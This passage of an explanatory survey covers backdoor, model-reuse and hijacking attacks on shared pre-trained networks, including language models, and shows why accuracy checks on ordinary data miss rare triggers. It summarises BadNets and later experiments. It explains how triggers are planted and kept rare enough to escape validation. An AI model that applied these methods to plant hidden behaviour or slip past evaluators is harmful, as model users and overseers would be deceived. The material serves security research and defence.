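# Backdoor and model-reuse attacks on pre-trained neural networks, and why accuracy tests miss them

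## Shared pre-trained models and the ways an attacker can alter them

A pre-trained model is a neural network that one party has trained and shared for others to use or adapt. Developers download these models from public websites and build their own systems on them. The supplier of a model can alter it, and so can anyone who intercepts the file on its way to the user. A careful attacker preserves the model's accuracy on ordinary data, which users commonly rely on when deciding whether to trust a downloaded model. The altered model misbehaves only on inputs the attacker chooses, or it performs a second task that its owner doesn't know about. Researchers introduced the first attacks of this kind on neural networks in 2017.

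### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it behaves. An image classifier, for example, takes in a picture as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each class it can recognise. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. The network computes these probabilities in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function before passing the result to the next layer. The designer chooses the network's architecture, which is the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect. Two networks with the same architecture but different weights can behave in entirely different ways.

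To train a network, the trainer collects examples with known answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. A network can do well on the examples it was trained on and badly on new ones, so the trainer keeps some examples out of training. Accuracy on these examples, called the held-out validation set, is the usual measure of a network's quality.

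*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2019), the first thorough treatment of backdoored networks, reports that training an image network takes weeks of computation on many processors. A user who starts from somebody else's weights and trains them further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning, can often get excellent results in a few hours on one processor.

Fine-tuning works because much of what a network learns is general. The early layers of an image network detect edges and shapes, which are useful for both road signs and X-rays. In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) therefore split a system into two parts. The feature extractor turns an input into a list of numbers that describe it, and the classifier uses that list to make a decision. In their skin-cancer example, the feature extractor comes from a network pre-trained on ImageNet,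 a large general image collection. The developer adds a new classifier for skin diseases and tunes the system on 80% of a collection of 3,239 labelled skin images, which is little data for training a large network from scratch. The developer can tune both parts or train only the classifier and leave the feature extractor unchanged.

Reusing pre-trained models was already common when researchers began to worry about it. Ji and colleagues found that, of 16,167 machine-learning projects active on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2016, 2,220 used at least one of five popular image networks. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *DITTO* that Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, now hosts millions of them, and that the attraction is lower development costs.

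### Who can make the change, and what each side knows

Several people stand between the training of a model and its use, and the literature casts each of them as the attacker:

- The publisher. In *SilentCall* (2026) the attacker trains the model and uploads it under their own name, which anyone can do on the public sites.
- The hired trainer. A user without enough computing power sends a description of the network and the training data to a contractor or cloud service, and gets weights back.
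- Someone with control over the place where the file sits. This may be a malicious maintainer, a thief who has taken over the publisher's account, or an intruder on the server. Gu and colleagues pointed out that the leading model catalogue of their day was a wiki, so an attacker could simply edit an entry to point to a different file.
- Someone on the network between server and user, who replaces the file during the download if the connection does not protect it.

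An attacker's change can also arrive in a later update. Ji and colleagues observe that developers are tempted to switch to updated versions of a pre-trained model without inspecting them closely.

These attackers differ a good deal in what they know. The hired trainer is in the strongest position because they have the user's training data and complete control over the training procedure. They can add false examples, change the algorithm's settings or write the weights by hand. A publisher has the same freedom with their own data. They can also test the result on any inputs they like before releasing it, as *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) states for small add-on components of language models. An attacker who only swaps a file starts from finished weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) assumes that this attacker has a small collection of text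 but cannot see the victim's private data or the model once it is running. Ji and colleagues assume an attacker with even less knowledge, who supplies only a feature extractor and does not know which classifier the developer will attach to it, how the developer will tune the system or on what data.

A person who downloads a model can read its weights, which is called white-box access. Someone who can only send the model inputs and see its answers has black-box access. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) nevertheless treats the typical downloader as having black-box access, because such a person usually cannot examine the training data or compare the model with the original weights. This is a fair description of what downloaders do in practice, though not of what they could do. A reader cannot tell what millions of weights do by looking at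 them, and there is no correct set to compare them with, because training the same network twice on the same data can give slightly different results. By contrast, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) assumes a user who reads every weight, knows what ordinary data look like and even knows the general method of attack, but does not know the trigger or the answer it is meant to produce. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on defences against backdoors, describe it as a standard assumption that the user also has a set of clean examples that were not used in training.

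The user can also run an integrity check, which compares a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) or a digital signature with the one the publisher gave out. This detects a file that someone swapped in transit, unless the attacker also replaced the published hash. It doesn't help against a dishonest publisher. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that agencies from eight countries issued jointly in March 2026, warns that such checks only verify that the file matches the source's version and don't account for changes made before publication.

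### The acceptance rule

Gu and colleagues wrote down what a cautious user does when a model arrives. The user does not fully trust the trainer and keeps a private validation set, V. On receiving a network F, the user measures its accuracy on V and accepts the network only if

accuracy(F, V) ≥ a*

where a* is a target that the user has fixed. It may come from the user's knowledge of the field, from the score of a simpler model that the user trained in-house, or from a contract with the trainer. Deciding by a score in this way is a performance check, and choosing a model from a public site by its benchmark results is a looser version of the same thing.

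The attacker's altered network must then pass the rule, or the user will throw it away. It must also give a different answer from an honestly trained network on every input with some secret property.

Two restrictions make this harder. The attacker never sees V, so they cannot tune the network to those particular examples, and they have to keep the architecture. Otherwise, they could add a second network to detect the secret property and a final layer that overrides the original network's answer whenever the property is present. But the user has specified the architecture, or can look it up, and would notice the extra parts. The attacker has to get the same effect through the weights alone, in a network designed for one task. Gu and colleagues found that ordinary image networks have enough capacity for both the intended task and the backdoor.

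The attacker can't see V, but this is the lesser obstacle. The rule requires only good average performance on ordinary data, which the attacker can measure with their own ordinary data before handing the model over. The rule also sets a fixed minimum instead of comparing the model with the honest network, which the user never sees. If honest training would have reached 92% accuracy and the user requires 88%, the attack can lower accuracy by up to four points and the model will still pass.

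A user may check a downloaded model twice, first when it arrives, often on a public validation set that comes with it, and again after fine-tuning, on data for the new task. The attacker's model has to pass both checks, even though fine-tuning changes the network before the second one and the new task may have a different number of classes.

### Three things an attacker may want

The best-known aim is to add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a pattern, a phrase or some other property. Gu and colleagues give the example of a road-sign classifier that is correct in nearly all circumstances but identifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it carries a particular sticker. A self-driving car that relied on this classifier might drive through the junction without stopping. This backdoor is targeted because the attacker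 chooses the wrong answer, whereas an untargeted backdoor only has to make the answer wrong. Both kinds require someone to get the trigger into the input, in this case by putting the sticker on the sign.

A model-reuse attack does without that step. The attacker alters a reusable component so that any system built on it fails on particular inputs chosen beforehand. In the example of Ji and colleagues, a skin-cancer system misreads the images of certain patients, taking a malignant growth for a harmless condition, and diagnoses everybody else as before. Nobody adds anything to the picture. The attacker needs to know the input in advance, and also needs one sample of the class they want it to land in. Since the copy that reaches the system may differ a little from the attacker's, Ji and colleagues also prepare the component for noisy and blurred versions of the same picture. (They call the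 chosen picture itself a "trigger", a usage that blurs the difference from a backdoor.)

In model hijacking, the attacker wants to use the model for a task of their own, not to cause errors. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, imagine a harmless image classifier that secretly also recognises faces in pornographic films. The attacker pairs each answer of the hidden task with one of the model's normal labels and slips examples into the training data of an owner who trains in good faith. The victim is therefore the model's trainer, who in the other cases would be the supplier. To use the hijacked model, the attacker submits a disguised picture and translates the label that comes back. The owner pays for the computing and may be held responsible for a service they did not know they were offering. Salem and colleagues regard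 a backdoor as a special case of hijacking in which the hidden task is to give every triggered input the same label.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers judge an attack by two numbers. One is clean accuracy, the share of inputs without a trigger that the model gets right. The acceptance rule measures this number.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Definitions differ in a detail that affects the figures. Write T(x) for the input x with the trigger added, and t for the label the attacker is after. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) defines the rate as the probability that the model answers t to T(x), with x drawn from the whole test set. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) first leaves out the inputs that belong to class t anyway:

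attack success rate = (inputs outside class t whose triggered version gets the answer t) / (all inputs outside class t)

The narrower count is better because it excludes inputs that already belong to class t. Suppose a test set has ten equally common classes, and the trigger has no effect on a perfectly accurate model. One input in ten already belongs to class t, so the broader definition would still give the attack a 10% success rate.

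Success rates for model-reuse attacks use a different unit. Ji and colleagues divide successful misclassifications by attempts, and each attempt is a newly altered model with its own chosen input. A rate of 90% would therefore mean that nine in ten such models misclassified their chosen input as the attacker intended. It would not measure the share of patients at risk. For hijacking, the corresponding figure is accuracy on the hidden task.

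An attacker wants both the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and the attack's success rate to be high. The user can measure only the accuracy, because measuring the success rate requires the trigger, the chosen input or the hidden task, which the attacker keeps secret.

### Other attacks that resemble these

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that a model that nobody has tampered with gets it wrong. The attacker looks for the model's weaknesses after it is in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classes these as evasion attacks, and Gu and colleagues call them "bugs in non-malicious models". They can be confused with backdoors because research on both uses stop signs with stickers. To fool an untampered network, the attacker has to compute a sticker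 that happens to work on it. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the sticker first and trains the network to respond to it, so the sticker can be inconspicuous. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to survive any fix for adversarial examples, since neural networks are meant to recognise properties of inputs and act on them.

Poisoning is a wider term for tampering with the training data or the model itself, and it includes some attacks that a performance check can easily detect. In availability poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model worse at everything. Vassilev and colleagues note that the usual performance figures tend to expose this because they drop sharply. Gu and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier attack on models that many users train jointly. An attacker who corrupted a tenth of the training data could get a whole class of inputs misclassified with a 99% success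 rate, but a validation set contains examples of that class, so testing on it would reveal the damage. Backdoor attackers often use false training examples too, but for a purpose that doesn't lower the score. Abad and colleagues also list malicious changes to the training code and direct edits to the weights as backdoor methods.

Malicious code in a model file is a different problem from a backdoor in the weights, although both can reach the user through the same download. Some file formats, most commonly Pickle, store instructions for rebuilding the model, which the user's computer runs when it loads the file. An attacker can add instructions, for instance to steal data, that run before the network has classified anything. This risk remains, as Qin and colleagues found Pickle files in 9.3% of the popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. Formats such as Safetensors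 avoid it by holding only data, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that Safetensors does not address malicious behaviour by the model. A scanner that looks for code will not find a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor consists of ordinary numbers stored where numbers belong.

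## Why a test on ordinary data misses rare inputs

Accuracy is an average, so a user who measures it on 10,000 ordinary pictures learns how often the model is right about pictures of that kind, but almost nothing about inputs that rarely appear among them. A backdoored model can therefore pass the test if its trigger is rare in ordinary data, however the attacker planted the backdoor.

### The bound on the difference in accuracy

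Let h be the honestly trained model and b the altered one. Let D be the distribution of ordinary inputs, meaning the source from which the user's test examples come. The argument has three premises:

1. A model's accuracy is the probability that it gives the right answer to an input from D.
2. h and b give the same answer to every input that has no trigger.
3. An input from D contains the trigger with probability q.

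The two models can then differ only on triggered inputs, which make up a fraction q of D. Even if h gets all of these right and b gets all of them wrong,

|accuracy(h) − accuracy(b)| ≤ q

The user tests the model on n inputs from D. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is no more than the sum of the n separate chances:

P(the test includes a triggered input) ≤ nq

Suppose the trigger occurs by accident in one ordinary input in a billion (q = 10⁻⁹), and the test has 10,000 inputs. The chance that the test includes a trigger is at most 1 in 100,000. Without a trigger, the altered model gets exactly the same score as the original. If the test does include one, the trigger adds one wrong answer. A model with 90% accuracy already gives about 1,000 wrong answers on such a test, so the user has no reason to investigate one more.

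An attacker can easily make q tiny because they choose the trigger. Gu and colleagues put a bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner of pictures of handwritten digits. They had checked that this corner was always dark in the ordinary pictures, so q was zero for that collection. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) likewise conclude from theory that the inputs that activate a backdoor must have "vanishing density" in the ordinary data if the backdoored model is to pass for an accurate honest one. The bound also covers model-reuse attacks, where q is the chance that a test input is the attacker's chosen picture or a near copy of it.

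Real alterations do not quite satisfy the second premise, because changing the weights usually changes a few answers on ordinary inputs too. If h and b disagree on a fraction r of the inputs without a trigger, the bound becomes q + r. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) includes this tolerance in its formal definition of a backdoor, which lets the altered function differ from the original on a random input with probability at most ε and requires it to differ on the trigger. Whether an actual attack passes a performance check therefore depends on how small the attacker can keep r, which researchers have to measure by experiment.

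### Why a perfect score does not help

Suppose the model gets all 10,000 test inputs right. If its true failure rate on D were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With n = 10,000, the user can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on at most about 0.03% of ordinary inputs.

That conclusion is sound for inputs drawn from D, but the attacker adds the trigger to every input they submit instead of sampling from D. A model that fails on one in a billion ordinary inputs may fail on 100% of the attacker's.

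Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds it accurate. The company can still sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells them how to change a few minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. Random spot-checks will not reveal this, because applications with exactly those details are rare.

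Natural faults can also be too rare for a small test to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a billion, its developer will probably not see it before release. But the harm is proportional to the rate, so a service that handles a billion queries should expect about one such answer. The developer can also extrapolate from the test, because the queries users send resemble the test queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test query was to produce the unwanted behaviour. The highest probability rose predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several other recent methods of estimating rare behaviour.

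Such forecasts depend on the likelihood of the behaviour varying gradually across queries, from almost never to sometimes. A backdoored model may not show this gradual variation, because it can behave normally on every input that lacks the complete trigger. Once an attacker has decided to use the trigger, the volume of traffic also doesn't determine how often it appears.

### Small losses and random variation

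If the alteration does cost some accuracy, the loss may be too small to distinguish from chance. A test score is an estimate from a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, for answers that are either right or wrong:

standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the score and n the number of independent questions. For a score of 90% on 10,000 inputs this is 0.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89.4% to 90.6%. Suppose an altered model is really 0.2 points worse than the honest one. If the user tests each on a separate sample of this size, the altered model will come out ahead about one time in three.

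Language model benchmarks are often smaller and noisier than this. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, notes that a gap of two points on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. Grouped questions add to the uncertainty, because several questions about one passage are not independent evidence. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points when the same models repeated small mathematics tests with different random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices. One of these tests has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds about three points.

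Training is also random, so an honest trainer who starts again with different initial weights or a different order of examples gets a different network. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. For ImageNet, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites earlier figures of 0.1 points for the standard deviation and 0.5 points for the range, over 50 runs. Fine-tuned language models can vary much more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the sampling error on a benchmark of 1,000 questions was 3.4 points either way, and the variation between training runs was about twice that.

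Ji and colleagues argue that developers would not suspect their altered feature extractors, because a developer would easily attribute an accuracy difference of less than 0.2% to random initial weights and data shuffling. A user who measures 89.7% accuracy on a model advertised at 90% has no good reason to reject it.

### Why networks have room for a backdoor

The argument so far assumes that a network can learn to respond to a trigger and still give its ordinary answers. The attacker cannot add a second network to detect the trigger, but training can produce an equivalent detector inside the original one. Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in their digit classifiers had become dedicated to recognising the trigger. They found no such filters in a road-sign network, but three groups of neurons in one of its later layers were active only when the trigger was present.

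Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, made the idea precise for classifiers with two classes. They define a problem's memorization capacity as the largest number of separate sets of inputs that can be given any labels while some classifier of the permitted type fits those labels and still labels ordinary data correctly with probability 1. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding mislabelled training examples if and only if the classifier can memorize at least one set of triggered inputs in this way. Manoj and Blum call the effect "learning two classifiers in one", and prove the result for a learner that chooses the classifier with the fewest errors on the training data.

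The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by whether the total is positive or negative. Suppose one corner pixel is always dark (zero) in ordinary pictures. Its weight then has no effect on those pictures, so an attacker can make it large enough that lighting up the pixel decides the class. More generally, if each input consists of d numbers but the ordinary data vary in only s independent directions, the memorization capacity is at least d − s. Manoj and Blum also describe a linear problem in which the ordinary data extend in every direction and the capacity is zero, so an attacker cannot add a backdoor without changing answers on ordinary data.

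Deep networks are much more flexible than linear classifiers. Ji and colleagues point to earlier evidence that many of them can memorize an entire training set, which suggests that memorizing one more picture requires little extra capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information hundreds of language models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters could memorize. They trained the models on random data, which have no patterns to learn, so anything a model retained was memorized. The models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, based on this and an earlier estimate.

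At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold about 5.4 billion bits. It takes about 62 bits to specify a phrase of four tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models read, from a vocabulary of 50,000. A backdoor needs more than this, because the network must also recognise the phrase in different contexts and produce the attacker's response. The model's capacity may also already be in use, since Morris and colleagues found that models trained on enough text fill up and then start to replace memorized details with general patterns. Even so, the backdoor could need many thousands of times more than 62 bits and still take up a small part of the total.

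### Larger tests, random searches and closer comparisons

A larger test set reduces the sampling error, though slowly: a hundred times as many inputs cut it to a tenth. Jordan's results suggest that this could help to expose a careless attacker. Most of the variation between his fully trained networks came from the limited size of the test set, and the variance in their true accuracy was about 20 times smaller than the variance in their scores. With enough data, a user who knew the usual accuracy of honest networks might therefore detect a model that was a few tenths of a point worse. Finding the trigger itself is a different matter, as these figures for independent test inputs show:

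| Share of ordinary inputs that contain the trigger (q) | Largest possible loss of accuracy from the trigger, in percentage points | Chance that 10,000 inputs include it | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | almost 100% | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 1% | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000001 | 0.001% | 3 billion |

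If the trigger never occurs in ordinary data, no amount of ordinary data will include it.

The user could instead guess possible triggers and test them. Some are easy to find this way. The digit images used by Gu and colleagues measure 28 by 28 pixels, so a tester who thought of lighting one pixel at a time would need only 784 versions of each image. Trigger phrases are much harder to find. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences, and trying a thousand a second would take roughly 200 million years.

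The tester also has to ask a question that reveals the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that correctly answers questions about capital cities even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When the prompt begins with a secret phrase, the model agrees with the user's suggestion. Its clean accuracy stays at about 88%, while the attack success rate is close to 100%. A tester who happened to try the secret phrase would still see nothing odd unless the question also contained a wrong suggestion.

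A trigger may be easier to find because inexact versions of it can also work. The Hacker News (2026), reporting on Microsoft research, says that partial or approximate versions of a trigger can activate a backdoor. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted backdoors in two 7-billion-parameter language models and found that altered trigger words could also produce harmful answers. They also conclude that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters, but in their own results for one attack on one model, the success rate was 66% with the trigger at the start and 18% with it at the end.

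Other evidence suggests that a language model may need most of the trigger phrase. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), a three-word trigger had a success rate of 99.23%, which fell to 20.94% when only one of the words was used. The fewer tokens the model needs, the easier the trigger is to find. If two particular tokens out of four were enough, there would be 2.5 billion pairs to try, which would take about a month at a thousand a second.

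A tester could also let the model generate text and hope that it reveals the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models tend to memorize the false examples from their training and can leak them. But unguided sampling is a weak way to exploit this. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined 512 texts from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Searches guided by the model's internal workings are more promising.

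Per-class scores can reveal damage that the average conceals. One of the backdoored road-sign networks built by Gu and colleagues had an average accuracy of 87.1%, against 90.0% for the clean network, but its accuracy on speed-limit signs was only 76.3%, against 88.3%. A user who checked each class would have had a better chance of noticing the damage. But per-class scores are noisier because each class has fewer examples. If 10,000 inputs fall equally into ten classes, the standard error at 90% accuracy rises from 0.3 points for the whole test to almost 1 point for each class. Per-class scores also cannot show how a network responds to a trigger if none of the test inputs contain it.

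A user who has a trusted model can also compare its answers with the suspect model's, input by input. Miller recommends this as a more sensitive way to compare averages, because two models tend to do badly on the same questions and taking the difference on each question removes some of that shared variation. If the trusted model is an exact copy of the clean original, any disagreement is suspicious, but the user could then use that copy instead of the suspect model.

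A user who trains their own copy of a network and compares it with the pre-trained one will find many innocent disagreements. Jordan cites earlier findings that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as either one makes a mistake. His networks had an average accuracy of 94.42%, which implies about 560 disagreements on 10,000 pictures. Only 36.2% of his 60,000 networks, all honestly trained, classified one of the test pictures correctly. A few disagreements due to a backdoor would not stand out, and the comparison would cover only the inputs that the user thought to test.

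Comparison is more promising when the user applies it to each new input as it arrives. Christiano and colleagues study this as a game in which a defender receives a model and one input, and must decide whether it is a backdoor trigger. The defender uses the model's answers to random ordinary inputs to predict the original model's answer to the suspect input, then compares that prediction with the model's actual answer. Here the backdoor's rarity helps the defender, because the altered answers are unlikely to appear among the examples used for the prediction.

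The method works only if the defender can learn the original function from few enough examples. This depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed almost every time if, and only if, ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. This condition is demanding for large networks because they can represent a very wide range of functions. The result also requires the trigger to be chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues note that hiding the backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger.

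### When accuracy does reveal an attack

A performance check can detect a backdoor whose trigger is common. If the trigger is a word that occurs in 2% of ordinary inputs, a test of 10,000 inputs will include about 200 that contain it. The backdoor could lower a score of 90% by up to two percentage points, which is more than six standard errors.

A test on ordinary data can also detect a clumsy alteration. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American road signs and retrained it on clean pictures of Swedish ones. To strengthen the backdoor, they increased the weights leading into the neurons that responded to the trigger. At the original strength, the Swedish network had a clean accuracy of 74.9%, slightly above the 72.7% of one without a backdoor. Multiplying the weights by 10 reduced clean accuracy to 71.3%, and multiplying them by 100 reduced it to 59.4%. Over the same range,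 accuracy on triggered pictures fell from 61.6% to 30.8%. In their digit experiments, too, a larger share of triggered pictures in the training data made the backdoor more reliable but increased the errors on ordinary pictures.

A smaller model is harder to attack. Ji and colleagues removed half of the filters from the feature extractor of a face-verification system and retrained it. The attack success rate was 28% higher on the full-sized version than on the reduced one, and accuracy was 13.3% higher. These figures do not separate the accuracy lost to the attack from the accuracy lost by shrinking the network, so they do not show that a user would have noticed anything wrong. Using a smaller network as a defence lowers accuracy, which is why Ji and colleagues doubt that it is practical.

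A network can lose a lot of accuracy and still pass the test if the target accuracy is too low. For example, a user who required only 55% on the Swedish signs would have accepted the network that scored 59.4%.

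## Experiments on image, speech and driving models

Experiments have tested how little an attacker can disturb a network's ordinary answers. Gu and colleagues ran the founding experiments in 2017, on handwritten digits and road signs. A year later, Ji and colleagues attacked systems for skin-cancer screening, speech recognition, face verification and steering, assuming an attacker who knew far less about the victim.

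### Backdoors in a digit classifier

Gu and colleagues used digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images in ten classes. Their network had a common design, with two convolutional layers, which pass small filters across the image, followed by two fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Trained without a backdoor, it classified 99.5% of the digits correctly.

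To add a backdoor, the researchers copied some of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them the label the attacker wanted, and trained the network on the enlarged set. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels. In some cases, training did not converge until the researchers changed settings such as the step size, which a hired trainer is free to do.

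The experiment tested two kinds of attack. In the single-target attack, the network was trained to classify one particular digit as another whenever the trigger pixel was lit, and each of the 90 possible pairs had its own network. In the all-to-all attack, the network was trained to classify every triggered digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4. This is harder because the network must still recognise the original digit to give the intended wrong label.

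Gu and colleagues report in the 2019 version of their paper that the 90 single-target networks had error rates of 0.45% to 0.67% on clean digits, compared with 0.5% for the honest network, so the worst was 0.17 points above the baseline. On triggered digits, these networks gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time. The all-to-all network had an error rate of 0.48% on clean digits, slightly better than the honest network, and gave over 99% of triggered digits the wrong label the attacker intended.

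A gap of 0.17 percentage points means 17 more mistakes in 10,000 digits, a third more than the honestly trained network makes. The standard error at this accuracy is only about 0.07 points, so a user who knew exactly how accurate honest training makes a network might have suspected the worst of the 90 networks. All 90 would still have passed a requirement of 99% accuracy.

In these experiments, the attack still worked when triggered pictures made up 10% of the training data, the smallest share that Gu and colleagues report. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, later repeated the attack on the same digits with a trigger on only 0.5% of the training pictures, and got a clean accuracy of 99.0% and an attack success rate of 96.1%.

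### Road signs and a Post-it note

The road-sign system had to find each sign in a photograph taken from a car and classify it as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign. Gu and colleagues trained it on a collection of 8,612 American images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. They digitally pasted the trigger onto the training images and scaled it to the size of the sign, but did not rotate it to match the sign's angle.

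In one version of the attack, the network had to read triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. All figures are percentages:

| Network | Stop signs, clean | Speed-limit signs, clean | Warning signs, clean | Average, clean | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 89.7 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 90.0 | – |
| Yellow square | 87.8 | 82.9 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 88.4 | 76.3 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 94.2 |
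| Flower | 89.9 | 84.7 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that the backdoored networks' average accuracies are comparable with the honest network's and that the backdoored networks would pass validation. That conclusion is fair for the yellow square and flower triggers, but the network with the bomb trigger lost 2.9 points and would fail if the user required 88% accuracy.

The average accuracies also don't show which classes the backdoors affected. All three backdoored networks were worse than the honest one at recognising clean speed-limit signs, the class to which the attack assigns stop signs, and the network with the bomb trigger was 12 points worse. All three were slightly better at warning signs, which offset part of the loss. The averages are not plain means of the three classes, presumably because some kinds of sign are more common in the test images. A plain mean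 would put the bomb network 4.3 points below the honest one instead of 2.9. Without the honest network's figures, a user who checked each class could not have known whether an attack had lowered accuracy on speed-limit signs or those signs were harder to recognise.

In the other version, the network was trained to give any triggered sign a random wrong label. With the yellow square as the trigger, its accuracy was 86.4% on clean signs and 1.3% on triggered signs. The square also lowered the accuracy of the network without a backdoor, from 90.0% to 82.0%, probably because it covers part of the sign. About eight points of the backdoored network's drop would therefore have happened without the backdoor.

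Gu and colleagues tested whether a trigger added to images by computer would also work on a real object. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The one picture they published shows that a paper trigger can work outdoors, but not how often a moving car would misread the sign from different distances, at different angles or in rain.

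### Retraining on Swedish signs

The next experiment simulated a user who downloads the backdoored American network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which come in five classes. The user keeps the convolutional layers unchanged and retrains the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. For comparison, Gu and colleagues did the same with the American network that had no backdoor. They also tried to strengthen the backdoor before the download by multiplying the weights into the neurons that are active only when the trigger is present.

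| Swedish network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on triggered signs (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the honest network | 72.7 | 70.2 | 2.5 |
| From the backdoored network | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| Strengthened 10 times | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| Strengthened 20 times | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| Strengthened 50 times | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| Strengthened 100 times | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

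Without strengthening, the backdoored network was 2.2 points more accurate than the honest one on clean signs, so someone choosing by performance would have picked it. Most of the advantage came from signs that give mandatory instructions, where it scored 69.0% and the honest network scored 55.3%. It was about four points less accurate on prohibitory and warning signs.

The backdoor survived the retraining in a much weaker form. The American network got almost every triggered sign wrong, while the Swedish network still got 61.6% of them right. The same neurons responded to the trigger in both networks, but the new layers were trained only on clean pictures, so they had probably never learned to turn that response into a particular wrong answer.

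Strengthening restored some of the effect, but clean accuracy fell as the strength increased. The paper's abstract mentions a 25% drop in accuracy when the trigger is present, which matches the version strengthened 20 times. That version scored 45.1% on triggered signs, against 70.2% for the clean network. Gu and colleagues report a 3% drop on clean signs, but in their figures the strengthened network is 4.4 points below the clean one. If the user required 70% accuracy on clean signs, the version strengthened 10 times would pass but the version strengthened 20 times would not. The attacker has to choose the strength without knowing what accuracy the user requires.

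The user in this experiment also made the attack easier by leaving the convolutional layers unchanged, because those layers contained the neurons that detect the trigger.

### Attacking only the feature extractor

Ji and colleagues gave their attacker a harder task: supplying only the feature extractor, f, without knowing anything about the classifier, g, that the developer will attach to it, not even how many classes it has. The attacker has only the target picture and one reference picture from the class to which the target should be assigned.

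The attacker cannot choose g's output directly, so they change f to make the target's features, which g receives, resemble those of the reference picture. A classifier that labels the reference picture correctly will then probably put the target in the same class.

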